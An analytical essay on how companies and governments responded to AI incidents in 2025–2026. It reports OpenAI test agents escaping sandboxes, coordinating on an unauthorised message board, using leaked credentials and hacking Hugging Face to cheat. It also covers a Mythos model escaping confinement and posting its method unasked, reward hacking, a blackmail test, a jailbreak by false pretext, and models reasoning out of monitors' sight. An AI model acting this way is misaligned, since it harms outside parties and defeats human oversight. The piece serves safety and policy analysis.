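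The evidence of distortion is stronger for the news coverage. Anthropic's explanation had a dull part, the missing training, and a vivid part, the influence of fiction about evil machines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) put the vivid part in its headline and opened by retelling Kyle Johnson's affair. Anthropic encouraged this by emphasizing the same part in a post on X. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reported that the problem was "now considered solved", but Anthropic had cautioned that its checks couldn't rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

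Nobody seems to have identified a less dramatic AI problem that lost government staff, money or time on a legislature's agenda because officials were thinking about blackmail. Without such a case, the reaction to the experiment shows that a staged scene can dominate public accounts of a 120-page safety document, but it doesn't show that the scene changed which dangers governments worked on.

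## What OpenAI saw before its agents broke into Hugging Face

The blackmail experiment was staged, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI had real warning signs from its own agents. Between July 11 and 13, hundreds of agents it was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. Agents had been breaking OpenAI's rules for two months by then, and several people at the company had seen signs of it.

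### The warnings in order

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, computer environments meant to be isolated from the internet and from one another. Many sandboxes could reach a shared server that supplied software packages.

| 2026 | Warning | Who saw it | Treated as | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Emails saying that OpenAI was monitoring its tests poorly | Top executives | A safety matter, but less urgent than the schedule | No new security measures |
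| May 8–13 | Agents leave notes for one another on the server | Apparently nobody | Nothing | None |
| May 26 | Agents use the notes and reach the internet against the rules | An internal team | Unknown | None reported |
| June 27 | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | Incident responders | A test oddity | Staff advise that the test can continue |
| July 4–5 | The server stops working | Incident responders | A technical fault, then a security breach | Repairs, and two days later more testing |

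OpenAI's report gives no official classifications, so those in the fourth column are inferences from what staff did.

The agents began leaving notes when they couldn't complete tasks. On May 12 an agent in training needed a file it couldn't access, so it left a message on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On May 13 other agents found such notes and began replying, which turned the server into a message board. That day, an agent looking for the same file used a login credential that a Hugging Face user had accidentally exposed online.

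On May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed "instances of disallowed internet access". OpenAI's report doesn't name the team or state whether the team told anyone. The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* criticizes OpenAI for not acting decisively then, about six weeks before the attack.

On June 27, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and worked out that the agents in the test were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

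The outage a week later got a much stronger response. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server, and they shut it down the same day. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. Testing resumed on July 7. The repairs addressed the flaw but not the agents' tendency to look for flaws, and agents reached the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

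OpenAI didn't immediately realize that its own agents had carried out the attack. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It found the connection on July 20. It then blocked ExploitGym, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

The earlier warnings became public in stages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered the first disclosure, which OpenAI made at a security conference on August 5. The technical report added the events of May. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had taken over Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site itself as early as May. OpenAI had mentioned the exposed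 credentials in August, but described the agent on May 13 as searching for a missing file. The company says it has no evidence linking the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on May 26 to the July attack.

The emails became public last, in a *New York Times* investigation that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had written to top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The *Times* saw the messages, but its account of what happened next relies on the employees.

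### When luck looks like success

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that people often don't become more careful after a near miss, even though it reveals a danger while doing little harm. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks on a spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the outcomes differed. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that a design flaw caused a problem but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission, and others that the same flaw destroyed the spacecraft. Participants judged the manager about as favorably after the near miss as after the success, and much more favorably than after the loss.

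Near misses also affected what people did next. In a simulation, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm that might damage it. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone was given the same chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley argue that a near miss makes a given probability feel less dangerous. Emotion can therefore make people feel safer after a warning, an effect that the claim about vivid warnings leaves out.

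Harmless outcomes are some evidence of safety, but usually not much. Suppose staff think it equally likely that an agent's escape has a 1% or a 10% chance of harming an outsider. After three harmless escapes, the probability that the lower figure is correct rises only from 50% to 57%:

0.99³ ÷ (0.99³ + 0.90³) ≈ 0.57

OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by May 26 without causing any damage that the company knew of, and the scanning in June broke nothing either. If staff took this to mean that the sandboxes were good enough, they made the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley describe. After the outage, OpenAI could also have counted it as a success that it caught the problem inside its own network. But nobody has published what the staff were thinking, so the near-miss effect is only a plausible explanation.

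The way a near miss is described also affects how people respond to it. In later experiments about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people who heard only that a storm had done no damage became less inclined to protect themselves, while those who heard how close the damage had come became more careful. This supports part of the claim, since the more alarming account produced more caution. Institutions could apply this finding by requiring staff to include in incident reports what would have happened if the agent had been slightly more capable or slightly less lucky.

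### Challenger and the normal oddity

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of a booster rocket. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA had come to accept the risk, and called the process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It worked roughly like this:

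1. Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged the seals.
2. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.
3. They analyzed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin for safety, and recorded it as an acceptable risk.
4. The next damage seemed normal because it resembled the last, and when it was slightly worse, they extended the limit.

No single step looked reckless to the people taking it. The presidential commission on the accident put much of the blame on schedule pressure and poor communication. Vaughan agreed that the schedule mattered, but she rejected the idea that managers knowingly broke safety rules to meet it. They had followed the rules, and NASA had already postponed the flight several times.

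The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the cold would stiffen the seals. They couldn't prove it, partly because the discussion focused on flights with seal damage. The commission later looked at all the flights. Seals had been damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage is about 0.3%. That figure is somewhat too low because the commission chose the dividing line afterward, but including the undamaged flights in the comparison would have revealed the warning.

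A frightening warning had not stopped the shuttle flights either. Six months earlier, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had written to his managers that a failed joint could kill people. Thiokol set up a team to work on the seals.

Something similar may have happened at OpenAI with reward hacking. OpenAI calls this kind of cheating a long-standing problem that affects every leading language model, so an agent looking for answers where it shouldn't was familiar. ExploitGym gave responders another reason not to worry, because when a test asks agents to hack, hacking looks like a sign that the test is working.

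The comparison is limited because NASA's engineers accepted the damage in formal reviews over about four years. At OpenAI, the attack came only six weeks after the team's observation, and there is no public evidence that anyone reviewed the behavior and declared it acceptable. The responders in June may just have made a quick decision about one strange alert.

### Was dullness the problem?

None of the warnings before July had a victim or an image, which fits the claim that emotionally flat warnings get less attention. But the response to each also has at least one simpler explanation.

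In early May, the main problem was a lack of monitoring. OpenAI had automated systems that checked models' visible reasoning, the step-by-step text they write while working, but used them mostly on its own staff's coding agents and less on research. After the attack, it reviewed millions of past runs. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, agents had increasingly probed parts of the system they weren't supposed to touch. The share of unauthorized messages had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious ones had increased sharply. This was the kind of slow failure the claim describes, but its lack of drama can't have caused the neglect if nobody had looked at the numbers, though it did take a dramatic incident to prompt the review.

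OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It built this monitoring after learning what to look for, so the estimate may be optimistic. Better monitoring also wouldn't have solved the problem on May 26 and June 27, when people saw what the agents were doing.

Divided responsibility explains those two dates better. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but in early July it was, in OpenAI's words, "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." OpenAI acknowledges that such behavior doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security, and it now plans to specify which teams must respond and who can stop a test. Even conscientious staff can lose a warning this way. If each of three people in a chain passes on 70% of warnings, only 34% reach the top.

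The deadline best explains what happened to the emails, because the executives gave it as their reason. It explains the later decisions less well, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The executives may also have found the worry about monitoring easier to set aside for a deadline because it was vague rather than frightening. We can't tell from the emails, since nobody sent the executives a more alarming version.

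Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI neglected security in general. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some employees had raised concerns since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Outside researchers told the *Times* that they had found ways to read employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. These discoveries were concrete and rather alarming, so if OpenAI was slow to act on them too, the warnings it neglected weren't all dull. OpenAI disputes this. In Yang (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the *Times* investigation, a spokesman says that the company takes every safety concern seriously and acts immediately on reports of security flaws.

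The June 27 alert best supports the idea that institutions overlook emotionally flat warnings. It reached responders as unusual network traffic, a routine event in computer security. The agents' own reasoning was far more striking. In July, an agent that discovered a later message board wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board ... We've found other agents!" Had responders read something like that in June, they might have called a researcher or stopped the test. But they did learn that the agents were communicating, and the team on May 26 had seen message board activity directly, so a striking fact was not always enough.

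The reaction to the outage doesn't fit the claim well either. A broken server is annoying but hardly frightening, yet OpenAI dealt with it within a day. The outage interrupted people's work, was clearly the security staff's responsibility, and came with strong evidence of a break-in. The company-wide response began only after July 20, when there was an outside victim. By then the harm was also much more serious and potentially expensive, so the timing doesn't show that emotion caused the wider response.

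Missing monitoring and divided responsibility explain most of the inaction, and the deadline explains the rest. Emotional flatness isn't needed to explain any of these decisions, though it may have contributed to the one in June. OpenAI's remedies mostly address the same causes. Under its new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes the response depend less on how serious an alert feels, provided the monitoring system grades it correctly.

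### What outsiders could examine

OpenAI's explanation relies partly on hindsight. The company writes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The appeal to hindsight is fair for the first notes in May, which would have been very hard to find in the records of many thousands of runs. It is less convincing for June 27, because the responders didn't need to know about the later attack to see that agents from supposedly isolated sandboxes were communicating and scanning the company's network. They had no rule that classified this as serious enough to stop a test.

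The independent investigation of the attack did not set out to test this explanation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts, many so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

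These findings cover the agents' actions and don't address what OpenAI's staff knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give the official period as June 26 to July 13, which includes the June alert and the outage, but almost all the transcripts they read came from July 7 or later. The investigation excluded the events of May. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation worked. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

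OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from what the researchers published. The researchers say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

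A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and demanded the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes. The criticism is right about the staff's inaction, which the investigation couldn't explain because it excluded the company's decisions. It is less fair to the arrangement as a whole, since OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, gave them more data when they pointed out gaps, and let them read the agents' unredacted reasoning. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes, which would cover more than this one did.

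Access may have become harder since then. On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter in which the three say they fear OpenAI will use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says all three repeatedly broke its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack.

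To choose between the explanations, an investigator would need the internal messages from May 26 and June 27 and a list of everyone who received them. They would also need to know how many other strange alerts the on-call staff dismissed that spring, and how many of those turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds of these false alarms, letting the test continue was a reasonable decision that happened to go wrong, but it is much harder to defend if there were only two or three.

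## Which AI incidents moved governments

Governments also had warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the eight months before OpenAI admitted responsibility in July 2026, the public learned of four other incidents in which an AI system hacked into computers or escaped from a test. At least one did far more damage than the Hugging Face attack, but none drew a similar burst of official letters and statements.

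### Four earlier incidents

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and divided the attacks into tasks that looked harmless. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details.

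The campaign made front pages in November. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay comparing all five incidents, describes the main response in Washington as a "sleepy congressional hearing" that also covered quantum and cloud computing.

In December 2025 a hacker began attacking Mexican government agencies with help from Claude and ChatGPT. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so some of these records must be duplicates or belong to companies or people who have died. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government… records* reports that the attacks hit nine agencies and ended in mid-February.

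Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered the attacks when it found the hacker's conversations with Claude publicly accessible online. It published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to make them sound dramatic. But Anthropic confirmed that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards. OpenAI said its tools had refused to help, and both companies banned the accounts involved. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco denied one, and the tax authority did not immediately comment.

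The third incident comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* presents it as a clear sign that models could break out of confinement and act without human initiative. The system card supports only part of this, because a simulated user had told an early version of the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher received its email while eating a sandwich in a park. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic adds that the model did not show it could reach its own weights, the numbers that make it work.

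Eleven pages later, the system card contains a duller finding that resembles the July attack more closely. During training, the model occasionally got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it cheat on its task. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At that rate, a training run of ten million episodes would contain about 1,000 successes. Anthropic called the behavior "highly concerning" but rare.

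The fourth incident became public on July 1, 2026, when Clark, writing for the security company Sysdig, described a ransomware attack in *JADEPUFFER* (2026). An AI agent broke into a server, encrypted 1,342 settings, deleted databases and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the settings even by paying. When one login failed, the agent found the cause and sent a working fix 31 seconds later, which is good evidence that no person was typing.

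Clark called the attack the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from end to end. But he told CyberScoop that a person had set up the operation and chosen the victim (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*). Expel also considers the attack less automated than the headlines suggested (*The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, 2026).

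| | Harm | The AI's autonomy | Announced by | Story value | Official response within about a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked campaign, November 2025 | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | High, but people chose the targets | Anthropic, in its own post | High | One shared hearing |
| Mexican agencies, February 2026 | Theft of tax and voter records | Fairly high, but a person directed it | Gambit, a startup | Medium | Denials, brief statements or silence |
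| Mythos sandbox, April 2026 | None known | Escape on request, public posts unasked | Anthropic, in a 244-page document | High | None known to the escape itself |
| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Destruction of one victim's data | High, but a person chose the victim | Sysdig | Medium | None known |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Theft of limited data and credentials | Very high: agents chose the victim unasked | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | High | Letters from Congress and states, regulators' statements |

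The ratings of story value are judgments, and they are hard to make fairly when the rater already knows which incident got the most attention.

Governments reacted strongly to Mythos, but mainly to what it could do. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June President Trump ordered officials to strengthen federal networks and create a classified process for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. Later that week, the government temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, its more restricted public counterpart, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls two weeks later.

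This measure was tougher than any known American response in the month after the Hugging Face attack, and it came without an attack or a victim. It counts against the idea that governments act only after a vivid event. But a model that might help criminals break into banks is frightening even before anyone uses it that way, so the case doesn't show that officials respond well to dull warnings.

### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

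Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on July 21, calling the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident". The next day Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure. These are the main official steps since then:

| 2026 | Step | Connection with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing | Direct: the subject of their letter |
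| August 3 | Fifteen Republican state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its data | Direct: the subject of their letter |
| Early August | The European Union opens talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a British regulator says it is monitoring developments | Direct, according to press reports |
| Early August | The White House completes a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities | Partial: Trump's June order already called for such tests |
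| September 29 | AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | Uncertain |
| By December 4 | Members of Congress put forward three major proposals on advanced AI | Uncertain |
| December | The European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Direct: both disclosed that their agents had hacked outsiders |

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes both letters of August 3. The attorneys general called the attack "unprecedented and alarming" and cited reports that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* describes the European and British statements as reactions to the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The European Union had also just gained new powers to enforce its AI law, so it could do more in August than after the earlier incidents.

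The September accord is harder to connect with the attack. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) places it after a September 12 essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for more oversight, and doesn't mention Hugging Face. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

The three proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to comply with such rules and startups could not.

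At least one relevant bill predated OpenAI's announcement. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, nearly four weeks earlier, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), by two researchers at the American security think tank. The bill had not passed by early December, unlike California's chatbot law.

The attack also prompted another AI company, Anthropic, to search its own records. Anthropic found that Claude models with accidental internet access had attacked three outside companies, the first of them in April. It had apparently overlooked these less vivid attacks for months.

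By December, the American government had responded to the attack mostly with letters, statements and voluntary commitments. It had paid the attack a lot of attention but taken little binding action, so it would be hard to call the response an overreaction.

### Why this incident drew more attention

Comparing the five incidents can show that a feature of the Hugging Face attack isn't enough to move governments, if another incident had the same feature and drew little response. The comparison can't separate the effects of features that were unique to the attack.

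*What Makes a Warning Shot?* begins with the explanation closest to the claim about emotional salience, that AI escaping and hacking a company makes "a damn good story". Its author thinks AI policy specialists rely too much on graphs of rising capability, which mean little to most decision-makers. But a good story wasn't enough to move governments in earlier cases. The Mythos escape was also a good story, and Futurism told it as one. The state-linked campaign had Chinese spies and front-page coverage.

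Journalists also shaped how the incident was described. OpenAI gave its July announcement the mild title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The next day, the German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), although the word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

The essay gives more weight to who reports an incident. OpenAI stressed that the attack mattered, whereas little-known security firms announced JadePuffer and the Mexican attacks, and Anthropic described the Mythos escape deep inside a long document. The essay considers the Mexican attacks probably the largest known misuse of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic never gave them a dedicated announcement. A prominent announcer wasn't enough either, since Anthropic did give the November campaign a dedicated announcement,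 and it led to only one shared hearing.

The two announcements of the Hugging Face attack are a closer comparison because they concerned the same break-in. Hugging Face said that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know whose. Officials sent their letters only after OpenAI said the agents were its own. OpenAI is much better known than Hugging Face, but its announcement also gave officials better reasons to act by revealing that the attack was unintended and that an American AI developer had lost control of its own test.

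Kahn and Forlini note that many people dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing, because calling a model dangerous also makes it sound powerful. That suspicion was harder to sustain in July, when the victim was the first to report the incident.

A third explanation is that the Hugging Face attack was more serious. People chose the targets in the state-linked campaign, the Mexican attacks and JadePuffer, and a simulated user requested the Mythos escape. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents chose an uninvolved company and attacked it without being told to. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this a "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world.

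The Mexican attacks caused more damage, but they mainly showed that a determined criminal could misuse AI. Identifying and banning criminals does not protect against an agent whose user has done nothing wrong. The Hugging Face attack also had some precedent. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes a May 2026 report by Dragos, an industrial security firm, on the hacking of a Mexican water utility. The attackers had not set out to reach the systems that control physical equipment, but Claude identified those systems as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. The precedent is only partial because a person had chosen to attack the utility.

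The attacks that Anthropic found in its own records are a better comparison, because those agents also attacked real companies that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic is as prominent as OpenAI and disclosed its cases only days later, yet the letters of August 3 went to OpenAI. The essay suggests that OpenAI's case was more serious because its agents had discovered a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI's announcement also came first, so officials may already have been preparing their letters when Anthropic's appeared. The European Union held talks with both companies.

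The fourth explanation is that governments act after several incidents have accumulated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the attack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments", including Mythos. If the number of incidents alone were enough, JadePuffer should have drawn a response, since it came after three others. This is a weak test, because ransomware is familiar and OpenAI's announcement replaced JadePuffer in the news after 20 days.

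Later incidents could better test whether officials respond to the total number of warnings or to novelty. On August 6, Meta disclosed another case of a model hacking. Across cases of similar severity, reactions should grow stronger if the total matters and fade if novelty does. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

Who could be blamed is another explanation, and it doesn't depend on emotion. After the state-linked campaign, the Mexican attacks and JadePuffer, people could blame a criminal or a foreign government, and in the first two cases Anthropic could present itself as helping to stop the hackers. After July the only party to blame was OpenAI. An attorney general can send an American company a letter telling it to preserve its records, but a Chinese hacking group would ignore one. American officials also had less reason to investigate thefts from Mexican agencies, especially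 when some of those agencies denied them.

So neither a good story, nor a prominent announcer, nor coming late in the series fully explains the stronger response by itself, though the three may have worked together. The agents chose a victim unprompted and an American company was plainly at fault, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these two facts. Both were good reasons for officials to act, so the stronger response isn't in itself evidence of emotional bias.

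The finding about Mythos's training is better evidence of neglect. It had already shown in April that a model would sometimes break network restrictions to cheat on a task, but it appeared as a rate in a long document. Outsiders did read the document for such signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discussed the escape and other reckless acts by early versions. But the government's known reactions to Mythos concerned its ability to find security flaws. The comparison is imperfect because a break-in at another company is more serious than cheating in training, but the underlying behavior was similar.

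Disclosure could produce the same pattern even if officials had no bias, because they can only respond to incidents they know about. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, points out that companies face more pressure to reveal incidents that harm outsiders than incidents inside their own systems, according to CNAS. One OpenAI employee told *TIME* that related incidents had been "happening for a while" internally.

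*What Makes a Warning Shot?* concludes that effective warning shots are "engineered, human creations" and calls for systems that bring important incidents to officials' attention. Such systems could have helped with the Mexican attacks. But good presentation also makes weak warnings more persuasive, so false alarms would increase. Someone would also need to grade the evidence before anyone wrote the story.

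### Containment or misalignment

OpenAI's agents were misaligned as well as badly contained. OpenAI identifies four behaviors behind the attack: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Better isolation would stop agents from acting on these tendencies outside a test, but it wouldn't remove them.

The persistence is the clearest example. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than one that some model had solved:

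(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times as likely

Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had found the right answer. They had read online that the test also checked whether an agent had found its answer by the intended method, and they were trying to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI's first response dealt mainly with security. On July 21 it listed stricter infrastructure controls, a forensic investigation and the repair of the software flaw, and promised in general terms to strengthen protections in training. By August 26 it planned to do more about the cause and was developing training that rewards models for recognizing an impossible task and stopping safely, and for refusing unauthorized instructions from other agents. It had also paused reinforcement learning on the latest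 models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

The plan in the OpenAI technical report still gives more space to containment, with about three pages on securing research systems and one on alignment, though page counts are a poor guide to money or effort. OpenAI attributes its stricter safeguards partly to its next model's abilities, so the attack alone doesn't explain them.

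Governments paid less attention to the cause. The House letter asked how well OpenAI "secures and monitors its testing environments", and the attorneys general complained about a lack of "reasonable controls or oversight". The White House framework tests how well models can hack, which doesn't show whether they would hack without being asked. The September accord's safety teams and auditors could examine alignment, but their value will depend on what companies let them see.

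CNAS put alignment research first among its four recommendations. It suggested that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission assure AI companies that working together on alignment wouldn't break competition law. It also wanted more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models. The office has about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for its British counterpart.

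People also drew conflicting policy lessons from the same attack. When American models refused to help Hugging Face analyze it, the company turned to a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that this showed the need for open models without such restrictions, while Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models.

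Officials had a good reason to begin with containment. An inspector can check whether a test computer has internet access, but there is no reliable test of whether a model is aligned, and CNAS describes alignment science as immature. The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would address alignment indirectly. According to Transformer, it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders. Liability would give companies a financial reason to fix the cause without Congress having to specify how.

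Isolation can't protect outsiders from agents that need the internet to do their jobs, as many commercial agents do. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. But this result comes from one hacking test, and it depends on those protections being in place, which they weren't for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

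## Slow trends without an incident

Governments responded to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had a specific date and an identifiable victim. Dangers that have neither are a harder test of the claim. Three good candidates are that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for overseeing them, that agents routinely cheat on tasks, and that people may gradually lose influence over the economy and the state.

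### The decline of visible reasoning

Before they had measured any decline, researchers warned that visible reasoning might stop being useful. The best-known warning is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), whose 41 authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Their argument starts with the transformer, the design most language models use. Within one step, information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction, from earlier to later. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write it down and read it back. A long enough chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the written text, where a person or another AI can check it. Models often write down their reasoning on easier tasks too, though they don't need to.

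Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity fragile. Training that rewards only correct answers could let a model's written reasoning drift away from ordinary language. The reasoning could also become a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer if training rewards it for looking acceptable, and new designs could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

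In January, the *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, repeated the request for published tests. OpenAI was still optimistic in March, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning and called this limitation reassuring.

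Six months later the company's tone had changed. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reported in the system card "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*). Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still readable.

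The clearest measurement comes from AISI, which gave models math problems to solve without writing any steps and graded each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, earlier models could solve problems of up to about 6 minutes, while Astra could solve problems of about 40 minutes. Earlier models would probably have had to write down some of their reasoning to solve a 20-minute problem, but Astra can apparently solve it without doing so. The times are estimates, and mathematics may be a poor guide to other kinds of reasoning, such as planning.

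In the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI still considers monitoring useful.

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for causes in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November. They found that models reason better without writing when they have lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

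perplexity = 1 ÷ (average probability the model gave to what actually came next)

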